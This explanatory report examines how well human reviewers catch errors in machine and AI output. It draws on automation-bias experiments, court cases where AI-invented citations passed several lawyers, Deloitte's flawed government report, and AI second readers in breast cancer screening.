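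Robodebt supports Thompson's claim that investigators can identify responsible individuals more often than people expect. But identifying them took a Royal Commission, a second inquiry with more than 40 witnesses, and 11 years from when the Cabinet committee approved the scheme.

The Robodebt Royal Commission also recommended changing what a clearance records. It said the standard wording on a Cabinet proposal should make obvious what advice officials are giving, on which legal risks, and who is giving it. If lawyers have advised on whether the proposal needs new legislation, the wording should also state whether the Australian Government Solicitor has reviewed that advice and agrees. With this wording, a reader in 2015 would have had a specific entry to question, although an official could still have falsified it.

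## Do two people catch more of a machine's mistakes than one?

The offices that cleared Bush's speeches could rely on one another. When a machine does the work first, every reviewer can rely on the machine as well. Automation bias means following a machine's output, or trusting the absence of a warning, instead of checking other available information. It leads to omission errors, in which people miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it, and commission errors, in which they follow a wrong instruction from the machine without checking it or despite evidence against it.

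Researchers first described automation bias in aviation, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites newer evidence from AI-assisted medical diagnosis. A second reviewer doesn't help when both people trust the machine on the same item.

### A co-pilot and a faulty monitor

In the 1990s, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick studied, with NASA funding, whether two people catch more of a machine's mistakes than one. Skitka describes the experiments in *Automation* (1998), and the three published the crew experiment in 2000.

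They first tested 80 students one at a time in a simple flight simulator. Each student kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick while watching gauges and a map. Half also had an automated aid that announced events and told them which button to press. These students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

Students with the aid did better overall, responding correctly to 89 of 100 events, compared with 84 for students without it. But they did much worse on the six events the aid failed to announce, missing 2.44 of them on average, compared with 0.18 for students without it.

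In the second experiment, 48 students flew alone and 96 flew in two-person crews. The aid gave each crew six chances to make an omission error and six to make a commission error. On average they made 1.85 omission errors and 3.25 commission errors, and a second crew member made no significant difference to either.

If a lone pilot misses 1.85 of six events on average, two people whose misses are independent should together miss about 0.6. The experiment was large enough to detect a benefit of that size but could easily have missed a benefit half as large. The result is therefore good evidence that the second person added much less than a fully independent checker would, but weaker evidence that they added nothing.

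The co-pilots were also in a poor position to help. They had to solve 75 multiplication problems while monitoring the flight, and only the pilot could press the buttons. A gauge that went into the red returned to normal after ten seconds, so a co-pilot had to notice the problem and get the pilot to act before then. Someone reviewing a document usually has more time and, under a four-eyes rule, can block the document by refusing to approve it.

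The researchers also tried different kinds of training. Students who learned about the two errors, and how to avoid them, made 2.59 commission errors, compared with 3.84 after the standard training. Telling students that they must verify the aid's instructions did not help significantly, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to each instruction. No training reduced omission errors. This makes sense, because when the aid misses something, there is no instruction to prompt people to check.

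A newer experiment suggests that warnings can also take time to work. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, people classified images with help from a simulated AI that was wrong about one type of image. In the first phase, warned participants misclassified 32 per cent of those images and unwarned participants misclassified 35 per cent. In the second phase, the gap was wider, with error rates of 15 per cent for warned participants and 24 per cent for unwarned participants.

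### When a group has to agree

A group can do worse than one person at rejecting a machine's wrong advice. Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, asked 326 people to predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. Everyone saw a short profile of each defendant and a prediction from COMPAS, an algorithm that courts in several US states have used.

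After practice cases in which they learned the true outcomes, 93 people decided alone. The others worked in 92 groups of two or three, who had to agree on an answer in a chatroom. Groups gave the same answer as the algorithm in 68 per cent of the cases it got wrong, compared with 53 per cent for individuals. They also rejected its correct predictions less often. These effects roughly cancelled out, and accuracy did not differ significantly, at 57.8 per cent for groups and 55.3 per cent for individuals.

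In the chat logs, some groups began by discussing the algorithm's prediction, and some used it to settle disagreements, which may explain why groups followed it more. One member asked, "Should we go with the machine?" A prediction used to settle a disagreement works like an extra vote that stays the same throughout the discussion.

A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose that each member judges independently, and exactly as individuals in the experiment did. Groups of three take a majority vote, and pairs who disagree follow the algorithm. The third row of the table gives the result, and the last row shows what would happen if either of two people could reject the algorithm's prediction:

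| Who decides | Wrong predictions rejected | Correct predictions rejected |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 47% | 37% |
| Group, after discussion | 32% | 24% |
| Calculated: majority of three, or algorithm breaks a pair's tie | 35% | 23% |
| Calculated: either of two can reject | 72% | 60% |

The third row is very close to what the groups did. Having to agree, with a machine available to break ties, is enough to produce the result, so the groups may have trusted the algorithm no more than individuals did and tried just as hard.

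The last row is closer to a four-eyes rule, and it has a much higher detection rate. It also has far more false alarms, because people in this experiment could barely tell the algorithm's good predictions from its bad ones. The algorithm was right only 57 per cent of the time on these cases. A second reviewer helps little if neither person can recognise an error.

Groups did have some advantages. They were about equally accurate for Black and white defendants, while individuals were 14 percentage points less accurate for Black defendants. Groups were also more confident than individuals when they correctly overruled the algorithm. Rejecting good advice is harmful too, and *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites a review by Hemmer and colleagues which found that people more often rely on AI too little than too much.

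### When people answer separately first

Natali, Marconi and colleagues got a more favourable result for groups in *Humans in the Group, Computers in the Coop*. They gave 46 master's students 19 logic puzzles and a simulated chatbot that answered 13 of the puzzles correctly. Each student first wrote down their own answer. Then 22 students consulted the chatbot alone, and the others worked in six groups of four.

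Students working alone with the chatbot got 69 per cent right, about the same as the chatbot itself. Groups that saw its answer before discussing the puzzle got 79 per cent right, and groups that saw it afterwards got 75 per cent. Groups were also less likely to replace a correct answer with a wrong one from the chatbot. There were only six groups, so these percentages are very uncertain.

The private answers may have helped, since each group began with four opinions that the chatbot had not influenced. The type of task probably mattered too. Someone who has solved a logic puzzle can show the others why the answer is right, but nobody in Chiang's chatrooms could prove that a defendant would reoffend. A group reviewing a document should therefore be better at correcting a wrong date, once somebody notices it, than a doubtful forecast.

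Advice from the same AI can make people's errors less alike. *Tool and Trainer?* (2025) calculated majority votes from the separate answers of people who diagnosed cancer with or without an AI's predictions. Without AI, voting raised accuracy from 67.8 to 70.5 per cent. With AI, voting raised it from 75.5 to 82.6 per cent, and people's errors overlapped much less. Presumably the AI helped with cases that had misled many people in the same way. These averages include cases the AI got right, so they don't show how well a vote corrects the AI's mistakes.

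Two other experiments looked at those mistakes separately, and their results are less encouraging. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a test in which Dratsch and colleagues showed suggested mammogram ratings to 27 radiologists. When the suggestion was wrong, very experienced readers rated 45.5 per cent of the mammograms correctly and inexperienced readers 19.8 per cent. When it was correct, both groups rated around 80 per cent correctly.

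If two of these readers independently judged the same wrong suggestion, at least one would be right 70 per cent of the time when both were very experienced, but only 36 per cent when both were inexperienced. They would still have to work out which of them was right.

The timing of the machine's advice may affect whether people make the same mistakes as each other. Baker, Hinton and colleagues (2026), in *The Timing Dependencies of Trust*, had 17 people identify targets from a simulated drone, then grouped their answers to form imaginary teams. When an AI instantly gave a false cue, individuals were right 50 per cent of the time and teams of eight 74 per cent. When a different AI gave a false cue after a delay, individuals were right 61 per cent of the time and teams of eight were right every time.

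Baker and colleagues attribute this to the delay, which let people form their own impression first. That is plausible, but the slower AI was also more accurate, which may be why people treated its cues differently. The team results also depend on weighting people's answers by their reaction times, which no ordinary approval process does.

### Checking after a robot

Machines that are nearly always right create a different problem. In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) asked 42 students to look for defects in images of circuit boards. Some worked alone. Others received boards on which a robot arm appeared to have already marked the defects, though the researchers had placed the marks themselves.

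The robot appeared to find every defect in the first three of four blocks, but it missed five in the last. Students who inspected after the robot found 3.3 of those five on average, and students working alone found 4.2. The difference is statistically significant only on a one-sided test, which checks for a loss but not a gain, so the study needs repeating.

The students who followed the robot seemed to be making an effort. They searched as much of each board as the others, took as long, and said they had tried hard. Cymek and colleagues suggest that they looked without fully taking in what they saw. If so, recording how long people have a document open won't tell an organisation whether they are checking a machine's work properly.

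Even with this loss, the robot and a student together found about 98 per cent of the 96 defects, because the robot had marked 91 of them. A student alone found about 80 per cent. The loss matters most where the remaining errors are serious or where a manager assumes that the person will catch nearly all of them.

Adding a second inspector might do little more than make up for the detections lost when inspectors see the robot's marks. If two people who see the marks each find 66 per cent of the defects the robot missed, and their misses are independent, together they will find 88 per cent. One person who had never seen the marks found 85 per cent.

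### Feeling responsible for a machine's mistake

People may feel more responsible when their partner is an AI. Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, asked 1,801 people in four studies to read about errors in a bank's loan department. In one study, participants imagined that an audit had blamed their two-member team for discriminating against applicants. They divided responsibility between themselves and their partner on a scale from 0 to 100. Those with an AI partner gave themselves 48 points on average, and those with a human partner gave themselves 41.

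The other studies found larger differences, about 9 to 14 points. The pattern held whether people judged themselves or somebody else, and whether the error was serious or trivial. Nyilasy and colleagues found that people saw the AI as less free to choose its actions, which explained part of the effect.

In theory, having one person check an AI's work alone might reduce diffusion of responsibility. In the search model of two selfish reviewers, each reads less because the other will bear part of the loss from a missed error. An AI can't be sacked or embarrassed, so its sole reviewer might expect to bear the whole loss and read more.

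The studies did not test whether two people catch more of a machine's mistakes than one, because participants divided up blame after learning about an error and had nothing to check. Nyilasy and colleagues acknowledge that they measured what people said about responsibility, not what they did. In the circuit-board experiment, students who followed the robot felt about as responsible as those working alone but found fewer defects, so how responsible people say they feel may not show how well they check.

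In the first flight experiment, Skitka found that students who felt the aid let them off-load responsibility made more errors of both kinds. But they reported this feeling afterwards, and trusting the aid too much could have caused both the feeling and the errors.

A second human reviewer could also weaken the effect. Each AI team in the loan studies had only one person, so nobody else could take the human share of the blame. Chiang and colleagues also asked their participants to divide responsibility for wrong decisions. Relative to an equal share, people in groups took no less blame than people working alone. But an equal share is half for one person working with an algorithm, and a third for each of two people working with one. If a bank has two people approve an AI's work instead of one, each may therefore feel less responsible.

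### From gauges and puzzles to long drafts

A student in the flight simulator could check an instruction by glancing at a gauge that was always right. Someone reviewing a 40-page draft may have to find a source, read it and decide whether it supports a sentence. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), 2,784 people checked an AI's suggestions about greenhouse gas emissions in company reports, and they made fewer corrections when a correction took extra effort. The flight experiments may therefore understate how often reviewers of long drafts make commission errors, although these reviewers have more than ten seconds to act.

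The findings on omissions probably apply more directly. A draft that omits a risk gives neither reviewer any warning of it, just as the silent aid gave its crews none. The reviewers can notice the omission only if they already know what the draft should contain.

The results for discussion groups apply to a committee that must agree on changes to an AI draft, particularly if the AI's wording stays when members can't agree. They are a poor guide to separate sign-offs, where one objection is enough to hold up the document. False alarms are also less damaging in draft review than in Chiang's experiment, where rejecting the algorithm's prediction immediately reversed the decision. An objection to a draft usually leads someone to look again, though this still takes time.

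The machine's accuracy matters as well. COMPAS was wrong in more than four cases in ten, which gave people plenty of reason to doubt it. The robot missed about one defect in 20. A good AI draft is more like the robot's boards, because most of what a reviewer checks will be right.

Reviewers may also never learn which of their approvals were mistakes. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) tested how people respond to persuasive advice from language models. People learned to rely less on a bad adviser when they were told the correct answers, and the researchers concluded that such feedback is necessary. Two colleagues who both approve a false claim give each other misleading feedback, because each sees that the other agreed.

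Sometimes the AI makes a mistake that its reviewers would have made anyway. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, doctors who saw an AI's wrong diagnosis gave the same one in 57 per cent of cases, compared with 40 per cent for doctors who never saw it, and the difference was not statistically significant. Hiding the AI's answer from a second doctor would not prevent these common-cause errors, which affect both people and the machine.

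The closest evidence on documents is more encouraging. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people checked whether court cases met the requirements for a default judgment, a ruling against someone who has not responded to a lawsuit. They caught most of the AI's wrong recommendations and were more accurate with the AI than without it. They judged each requirement separately, which may have made errors easier to find than in continuous text. The study compared people with and without AI, so it doesn't show what a second person would have added.

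An AI that didn't write a draft can also help several people review it together. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026), three-person groups chose among job candidates when each member knew facts that the others did not. With a language model guiding the discussion, 56.5 per cent of groups agreed on the best candidate, compared with 32.6 per cent without it. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, Rothschild and Hofman, 2025) found no significant effect on decisions in a similar experiment with 281 groups and an older model, GPT-4o. If the newer result holds up, an AI could help reviewers from different offices pool what they know about a draft, provided they review it at all. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), which summarises research on code written by AI agents, reports that many of the agents' proposed changes receive no human review, although reviewers go through more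 rounds with AI-written code than with human-written code.

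## How have errors in AI drafts got past several human reviewers?

The people in those experiments knew they were checking a machine's work. In several documented failures, some reviewers did not know this, because a colleague had passed on AI-generated text as if it were their own. The best records come from US courts, which made lawyers explain under penalty of perjury what each had done, and from an Australian government department that released its emails.

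| Document | Who used AI | Who found the errors |
|---|---|---|
| Brief in *Lacey v. State Farm*, April 2025 | A lawyer at one of the two firms on the case | The official deciding the dispute |
| Two motions in *Johnson v. Dunn*, May 2025 | A supervising partner | The other side's lawyers |
| Court opinion in New Jersey, June 2025 | A judge's intern | Defence lawyers |
| Court order in Mississippi, July 2025 | A judge's law clerk | The defendants |
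| Deloitte report for the Australian government, July 2025 | Deloitte's staff | An academic |

### An outline that passed between two law firms

*Lacey v. State Farm* is a dispute between a policyholder and her insurer. The court appointed Michael Wilner, a retired magistrate judge, as special master to decide which documents the insurer could keep private. In April 2025 he asked both sides for an extra brief. The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California (2025) published his later order together with the lawyers' sworn declarations, which give an almost daily account of what happened.

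Two firms, Ellis George and K&L Gates, represented Lacey. Trent Copeland of Ellis George used several AI tools to produce an outline with legal citations. He emailed it to K&L Gates without mentioning the AI, and nobody there asked where the citations came from. An associate at K&L Gates turned the outline into a brief. He added and verified cases he had found in Westlaw, a legal database, but didn't verify the citations from Copeland. The associate had once worked at Ellis George, respected its standards, and believed the citations were "already cite checked", meaning somebody had looked each one up.

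A K&L Gates partner read the draft over the weekend and made general comments, but he didn't look up the citations either. Copeland had said Ellis George would finalise and file the brief, and the partner presumed this would include a citation check. The associate thought the check had already been done. Copeland later accepted responsibility for failing to check the citations or ask anyone else to.

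About nine of the 27 citations were wrong, and at least two of the cases did not exist. Wilner noticed because he looked up some of the authorities, which had persuaded or at least intrigued him. He was probably the last person who could have caught the errors before they affected a ruling. Both sides had filed at the same time with no right of reply, so the insurer's lawyers could not answer the brief.

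The lawyers' response to his first email is harder to excuse than the original mistake. Wilner had asked about two citations. Later that day they sent a revised brief that dealt with those two and still contained about half a dozen other AI errors. The associate confirmed the replacement wording and went no further. The partner realised by then that any citation check had gone wrong, but he was confident that the trouble was limited to the two citations Wilner had noticed. (Wilner's order attributes the revised brief to K&L Gates. The partner's declaration is that Copeland filed it and the associate sent the covering email.)

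Copeland, the associate and the partner all skipped the citation check until Wilner ordered the lawyers to explain themselves. Each then went through every citation, and their lists of errors were nearly identical. Copeland had compared his findings with his colleagues', so the lists aren't independent, but they suggest that the errors were easy to find once somebody looked.

Wilner refused to consider the briefs, denied Lacey the documents she wanted, and ordered the two firms to pay $31,100. He called the affair a "collective debacle" and did not punish any individual.

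### A supervisor's additions

In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), a reviewer added false citations to two routine motions. The law firm Butler Snow was defending Jefferson Dunn, the former head of Alabama's prisons, against a lawsuit by a prisoner. According to the sanctions order from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama, William Cranford drafted the motions and sent them to the two partners who supervised him, Matthew Reeves and William Lunsford. Reeves added supporting citations from ChatGPT without looking them up, and five were false.

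Cranford checked the additions for grammar and typing errors, then signed and filed both motions. He told the court that he did not normally check citations that his supervisors had added. Lunsford said that in their group, whoever added a citation was expected to make sure it was right. This division of labour is sensible as long as everyone keeps to it, but if one person fails to check a citation, nobody else will notice the error.

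Lunsford did not read the first motion. He scanned the second on a Sunday evening and approved it within about 15 minutes. In an unusually direct admission, he wrote that because Reeves had already reviewed it, he looked at it in less detail than he would have "if I was the sole reviewing attorney".

Even so, the admission doesn't prove that a sole reviewer would have caught the errors. The court concluded from Lunsford's own account that it would have been extremely unusual for him to verify a motion's contents. He might have read the arguments more carefully and still not looked up any of the cases.

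Each motion was signed with four lawyers' names, but only two of the four had read the first motion. Three had at least looked at the second, and Cranford had included the fourth name by mistake. The prisoner's lawyers found the false citations about a week after the first motion and suspected that AI had produced them.

The judge treated each lawyer separately, much as Thompson recommends for officials who share in a failure. She publicly reprimanded Reeves, Cranford and Lunsford, removed them from the case and referred them to the licensing authorities. She released the firm and the two lawyers who had taken no part. Cranford acknowledged that by signing the motions he had vouched for everything in them, but this full formal responsibility had not led him to check them.

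Butler Snow had also warned its lawyers in June 2023 that AI output could look perfectly researched but be wrong. Reeves knew but ignored the firm's policy, which required lawyers to get written permission before using AI tools for research and then to check the results in full.

### Two court documents that missed their review

Judges' staff made similar mistakes that summer. Neals (2025), a federal judge in New Jersey, wrote to the courts' administrative office that a law school intern had used ChatGPT to research a securities case. The intern told nobody and broke the rules of both the judge's chambers and the law school. Wingate (2025), a federal judge in Mississippi, wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft a temporary restraining order.

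Both judges wrote that every draft normally goes through several levels of review, including citation checks. In each case, an early draft went onto the public record before that review took place.

The defence lawyers in New Jersey complained three weeks later. According to Grassley (2025), the senator whose questions prompted the two letters, they said the opinion attributed statements to the defendants that they had never made and misstated the outcomes of earlier cases. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use* adds that the flawed orders misquoted state law and referred to people who were not in the case. In Mississippi, the defendants asked for a correction, and the court replaced the order three days after issuing it.

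These cases provide very little evidence of how well layered review catches AI errors, because the review never took place. They show that several levels of review give no protection if staff can publish a document before the reviews are finished. Neither judge explained who had filed the draft or whether he had read it himself.

Wingate now requires a second law clerk to review every draft independently, and has staff print each cited case and attach it to the final version. Printing looks like the better safeguard, because staff can't print a case that doesn't exist, while the second clerk helps only if the draft reaches them.

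### Deloitte's check, and the department's

Unlike the lawyers, Deloitte's staff checked the AI's work, but they still missed errors. Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations had hired Deloitte to examine the computer system that automates penalties for jobseekers, and agreed that the firm could use AI to analyse the system's code.

In a letter of 2 September 2025 to the Department of Finance, Deloitte (2025) disclosed that its staff had also used AI to shorten the summary of a court case and to complete and format the citations. For the citations, they gave the AI their list of sources, their draft citations and a style guide. Staff review of the output "corrected some errors", but not all.

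The check may have been weak because the job was to format citations. Someone who believes a tool has only tidied a citation's punctuation has little reason to ask whether the book exists, but here the AI had changed the content as well as the format.

DEWR's own reading of the draft had the same limit. Emails released under freedom-of-information law (DEWR, *Documents Released Under FOI*, 2025) show that an official sent Deloitte a list of 12 "initial formatting issues" on 1 July, three days before the date of the final report. Nine were broken links and three concerned page numbers. None was an invented source, although the draft presumably contained several. The official had plainly checked the footnotes with some care, but the invented works that later came to light were books and articles cited without links, so someone clicking on links would have missed them.

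Storyboard18's *Deloitte to repay Australian govt over flawed $440,000 report aided by AI* names Christopher Rudge of the University of Sydney as the academic who recognised that something was wrong. On 22 August a journalist told DEWR that two books cited in the report did not exist, and that their supposed author had confirmed it. Five days later the journalist raised further errors. The report misspelt a judge's name and quoted the judge from two numbered paragraphs of a court order, but the order contained neither the quotation nor the paragraphs. When officials finally looked up the citations one by one, they found other works they could not trace, and an article cited with its two authors' first names swapped.

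Deloitte has given two accounts of its review. The September letter describes staff reviewing the AI's output in line with their training and the firm's policies. In an apology dated 14 October, Deloitte (2025) accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". The September account is more specific and describes a weak check, while the October one is closer to describing a skipped check. Both could be true if staff checked the output and the firm then left out a later stage of review, but neither letter describes such a stage.

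In a separate release, DEWR's *Documents released under FOI* (2025), a deputy secretary also complained that Deloitte had apologised for badly transcribed references without mentioning that AI had caused the errors. She asked Deloitte to return the final payment of A$97,587.

Deloitte's chief risk officer then directed an independent review of the whole report. Region, an Australian news site, reported that the corrected version DEWR published on 3 October removed more than a dozen errors. DEWR replaced that version on 3 February 2026 "to address identified corrections", according to a note on its *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025). The note doesn't specify the corrections, so they may have had nothing to do with AI.

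### Why nobody sees that the work is missing

Unfinished human work often looks unfinished. A lawyer who can't find a case to support an argument, for example, will usually leave a gap or a note to look for one. ChatGPT gave Reeves citations with party names, court, date, page number and Westlaw reference. One of those references led to a maritime injury case that had nothing to do with the argument, but the citation looked just like one that somebody had taken the time to find.

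*HAIF* (Bara, 2026), a proposed framework for teams that work with AI, argues that AI output needs more scrutiny but gets less because it looks polished. Bara offers no data for this, and neither court case can show whether this is true, because the lawyers who skipped the check thought they were reading a colleague's research.

The false citations also supported arguments that were mostly sound. Lawyers in both *Lacey* and *Johnson* pointed out that real cases supported the same points of law. Both courts rejected this defence, but it helps explain why reviewers missed the errors. A reviewer who knew the law well could agree with the whole draft and see no reason to look up the cases it cited.

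### The first reader who looks like an author

In an ordinary review chain, the author has read the sources and a second person checks the draft. Someone who asks an AI system for a draft is its first reviewer, but once they email it to a colleague, they look like its author. The colleague then assumes they did research that no person has done.

A four-eyes rule can lose one of its two checks without anyone noticing if the sender forwards an AI's text without checking it. If each person who looks up the citations independently finds 70 per cent of the false ones, a sender and recipient who both look will find 91 per cent between them. If only the recipient looks, they will find 70 per cent. If the recipient doesn't look either, because they assume the sender has, neither will find any, even though both names are on the document.

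The recipient's trust is understandable. In Lijo's example, a reviewer who thinks that fewer than one draft in 120 contains a serious error should not check at all. That may be a fair estimate for a trusted colleague's own research, but a third of the citations in Copeland's brief were wrong.

Telling the recipient that AI was used ought to correct that estimate. Copeland, Reeves and the New Jersey intern did not tell anyone, and Copeland later said that he should have, so that his team could guard against errors. But *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (Choudhuri, Meijer and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier research which found that disclosure can make colleagues trust the sender less and think them less competent. Disclosure is also not enough on its own, since Deloitte's staff knew that AI had completed the citations and still missed some of the errors.

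### Who pays for the check

Bara points out that an AI system can produce a 20-page report in seconds, but checking it takes hours. If the sender doesn't check it, the recipient has to do so or risk missing errors.

Choudhuri and colleagues surveyed 1,534 Microsoft employees about what they wanted from human and AI co-workers. They call for tools and workplaces designed as much for people who receive AI-supported work as for those who produce it. They cite an earlier survey, which found that 38 per cent of US desk workers had received "workslop", poor AI-generated work that somebody else has to deal with, and that they spent an estimated 3.4 hours a month on it. These figures suggest that the problem is common, at least as recipients see it, but they don't show how often recipients found the errors.

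*Lacey* is a rare case in which the cost of one such shift is known. The lawyers explained that they had been looking for ways to save time while resources were short. Looking up 27 citations would probably have taken one person a few hours. Wilner's fees for dealing with the consequences, which included reading several versions of the brief, holding a hearing and writing orders, came to about $26,100. He made the two firms pay, but a colleague who spends an afternoon repairing an AI-written memo can't charge anyone for that time.

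### The errors that reviewers caught

Like the bank errors, these incidents are a biased sample, because a false citation that an associate deletes before filing never leads to a court order. They therefore can't show what share of errors reviewers catch. Ten public incidents could result from 20 faulty drafts if reviewers caught half of them, or from 1,000 if they caught 99 per cent. Outsiders found the errors in all five documents here, but that isn't evidence that insiders are bad at finding errors, because errors that insiders caught in time would not have led to an incident.

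The record also omits errors that nobody has found, and these are probably of a different kind. An opponent in litigation has every reason to check citations, and a search can prove within minutes that a case doesn't exist. Showing that a real source doesn't support the claim attached to it takes much longer. The journalist who wrote to DEWR raised one possible example, in which the Deloitte report cited a real scholar's article, under a false title, to justify a point about software design, when the article argued against excessive conditions on welfare. Anyone who checked only whether the author and journal existed would have passed it. An internal memo with the same fault may never be read by anyone who knows the article.

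*Johnson* produced the nearest thing to a full count of errors. Butler Snow paid another firm to check the lawyers' earlier work, and 28 lawyers there went through more than 2,400 citations in 330 filings without finding another invented case. The group's habit of trusting whoever added a citation had apparently worked for at least two years. But Reeves told the court that he had never used ChatGPT for citations in any other filing, so the audit covered almost entirely human research. It also covered only finished documents, not drafts, so it could not measure how many errors the reviewers had caught.

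## Can an AI take the place of one reviewer?

Breast screening offers the best evidence, because researchers have tested AI alongside or in place of the usual two readers on hundreds of thousands of women.

*Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) describes three ways to use AI. An AI can be an independent second reader, deciding separately from one radiologist whether to recall a woman. If they disagree, the case usually goes to arbitration, where a third reader or a group decides, as already happens in English screening. An AI can also do triage, scoring each mammogram first to determine how many people read it. Or it can mark suspicious areas on the image and leave every decision to the radiologists.

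### Fewer readings, more arbitration

Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, tested the first arrangement on the records of 50,000 women from two London centres. They kept the first reader's original decision and replaced the second reader's with one from a Google AI. Google researchers took part in the study. Earlier studies had mostly simulated arbitration, but in this one 22 readers worked in pairs to settle the disputed cases. Their decisions did not affect anyone's care.

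The number of human readings fell by 46 per cent. It did not quite halve because the AI could not process about 9 per cent of cases, such as women with implants, and these still needed two people. But arbitrations increased:

| | Centre that arbitrates only disagreements | Centre that arbitrates every recall |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrations with two human readers | 891 | 2,558 |
| Arbitrations with one human and the AI | 2,158 (+142%) | 3,125 (+22%) |
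| Cancers found per 1,000 women, two humans | 7.3 | 7.9 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women, one human and the AI | 7.6 | 8.0 |

The small differences in cancers found could easily be due to chance. Warren and colleagues set out to show that the AI arrangement was no more than five percentage points worse than two human readers, and they showed this for both missed cancers and false alarms.

A larger study of the same AI, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026), used the records of 115,973 women from five UK services. Its results seem more promising. Human readings again fell by about 46 per cent, while arbitrations rose by 60 per cent. If each arbitration counts as five readings, total reading time fell by 32 per cent. Cancer detection rose by 17.7 per cent, but this figure comes from a simulation and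 counts cancers before arbitration.

Arbitration can remove most of such a gain, as Warren's results show. Before arbitration, the first reader and the AI had together flagged about 70 more cancers than the two human readers had. After arbitration, the difference was about nine.

The arbitrators overruled the AI on 93 women who did have cancer. In 80 of these cases, the original screening had also missed the cancer, which came to light later. The arbitrators had some good reasons to doubt the AI. It had marked the wrong place in 36 of the 84 cases where the cancer's position was known and, unlike the arbitrators, it could not compare a mammogram with the woman's earlier ones. They also correctly overruled it in 74 per cent of the cases where it had recalled a healthy woman. But they rejected 24 cancers that the AI had marked correctly, with no stray marks elsewhere. An AI second reader can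 therefore help find more cancers only if arbitrators can tell when it is right.

Arbitration is also much better at removing an AI's false alarms than at correcting its misses. Baek, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening*, simulated the same arrangement for photographs of the retina. For diabetic eye disease, arbitration corrected at least 90 per cent of the AI's false alarms but only about half of its misses. For age-related macular degeneration, on which the specialists often disagreed, it corrected between 3 and 30 per cent of the misses, depending on which specialists took part. If the human reader misses the same disease as the AI, the two don't disagree, so the case never goes to arbitration.

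An AI's false alarm rate can also change when it moves to a new setting. Kelly and colleagues ran the software on new mammograms at 12 London sites without showing anyone the results. They had set its threshold using images from 2016, and in 2023 it flagged 11 to 12 per cent of women, while the first human readers flagged 4 to 5 per cent. The team had to adjust the threshold after about two weeks, and at one service the AI still flagged 10 per cent. At that rate, arbitrators would have had far more work than the earlier records suggested.

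### Trials in Sweden and Germany

The strongest evidence comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to standard double reading or AI-supported screening. The AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas on the higher-risk images. One radiologist read mammograms scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10, the highest risk.

Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that screening with AI took 44 per cent fewer screen readings and found 29 per cent more cancers. In the final results, there were 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. Interval cancers are those that doctors diagnose after a normal screening and before the next one is due.

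That is 12 per cent fewer, but it isn't firm evidence of a reduction. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) gives a plausible range from 35 per cent fewer to 18 per cent more. The trial did rule out an increase of 20 per cent or more, which was its aim. Screening with AI also caught 80.5 per cent of cancers, compared with 73.8 per cent for standard double reading. This difference was statistically significant, and false alarms did not increase.

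Germany's study was larger, with about 462,000 women, but not randomised. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025), two radiologists still read every mammogram, and each chose case by case whether to use the AI. After adjustment for differences between the groups, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women when at least one of them used the AI and 5.7 when neither did. They recalled slightly fewer women with AI, but that difference could be due to chance.

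More than half of the extra cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form confined to the milk ducts. The increase in invasive cancers was small enough to be due to chance. Several of the researchers worked for the company that makes the software.

The German software influenced radiologists in two ways. It tagged the least suspicious mammograms "normal" before anyone read them. Its "safety net" raised an alert only after a radiologist had judged a highly suspicious image harmless. Radiologists saw 2,233 of these alerts and accepted 1,077, and 204 of the women concerned had cancer. The other radiologist might have caught some of those cancers anyway.

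The "normal" tag may have made radiologists less careful. They averaged 39 seconds on tagged images and 67 seconds on the rest, though the tagged images were presumably also easier to read. Among images the software rated normal, radiologists found 0.13 cancers per 1,000 in the AI group and 0.23 in the control group, which did not see the tag. If less careful reading explains the whole gap, the tag led radiologists to miss about 16 cancers, far fewer than the number found after alerts. The counts are too small to be sure that it caused any misses.

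The average effect on detection across studies is smaller than the German result. Sossavi and colleagues pooled 13 studies, mostly simulations, covering about a million screenings. Detection with AI was 1.01 times that of conventional reading, with a plausible range from 0.96 to 1.07. Using AI for triage reduced recalls by 11 per cent without reducing the number of cancers detected. Replacing the second reader with AI also left detection about the same, but in one simulation it quadrupled arbitrations.

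Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues (2026), in *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, found that detection improved more in non-randomised studies than in prospective trials overall. They warn that differences between the groups could explain this, and support using AI as a second reader or for triage, but not as a complete replacement for radiologists.

### Why the AI finds what a colleague missed

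In Kelly's study, the first human reader flagged 7.5 cancers per 1,000 women. Adding a second human raised this to about 8.7, and adding the AI instead raised it to 10.2. The first reader and the AI together found 231 cancers that the two humans missed, and missed 40 that the two humans found.

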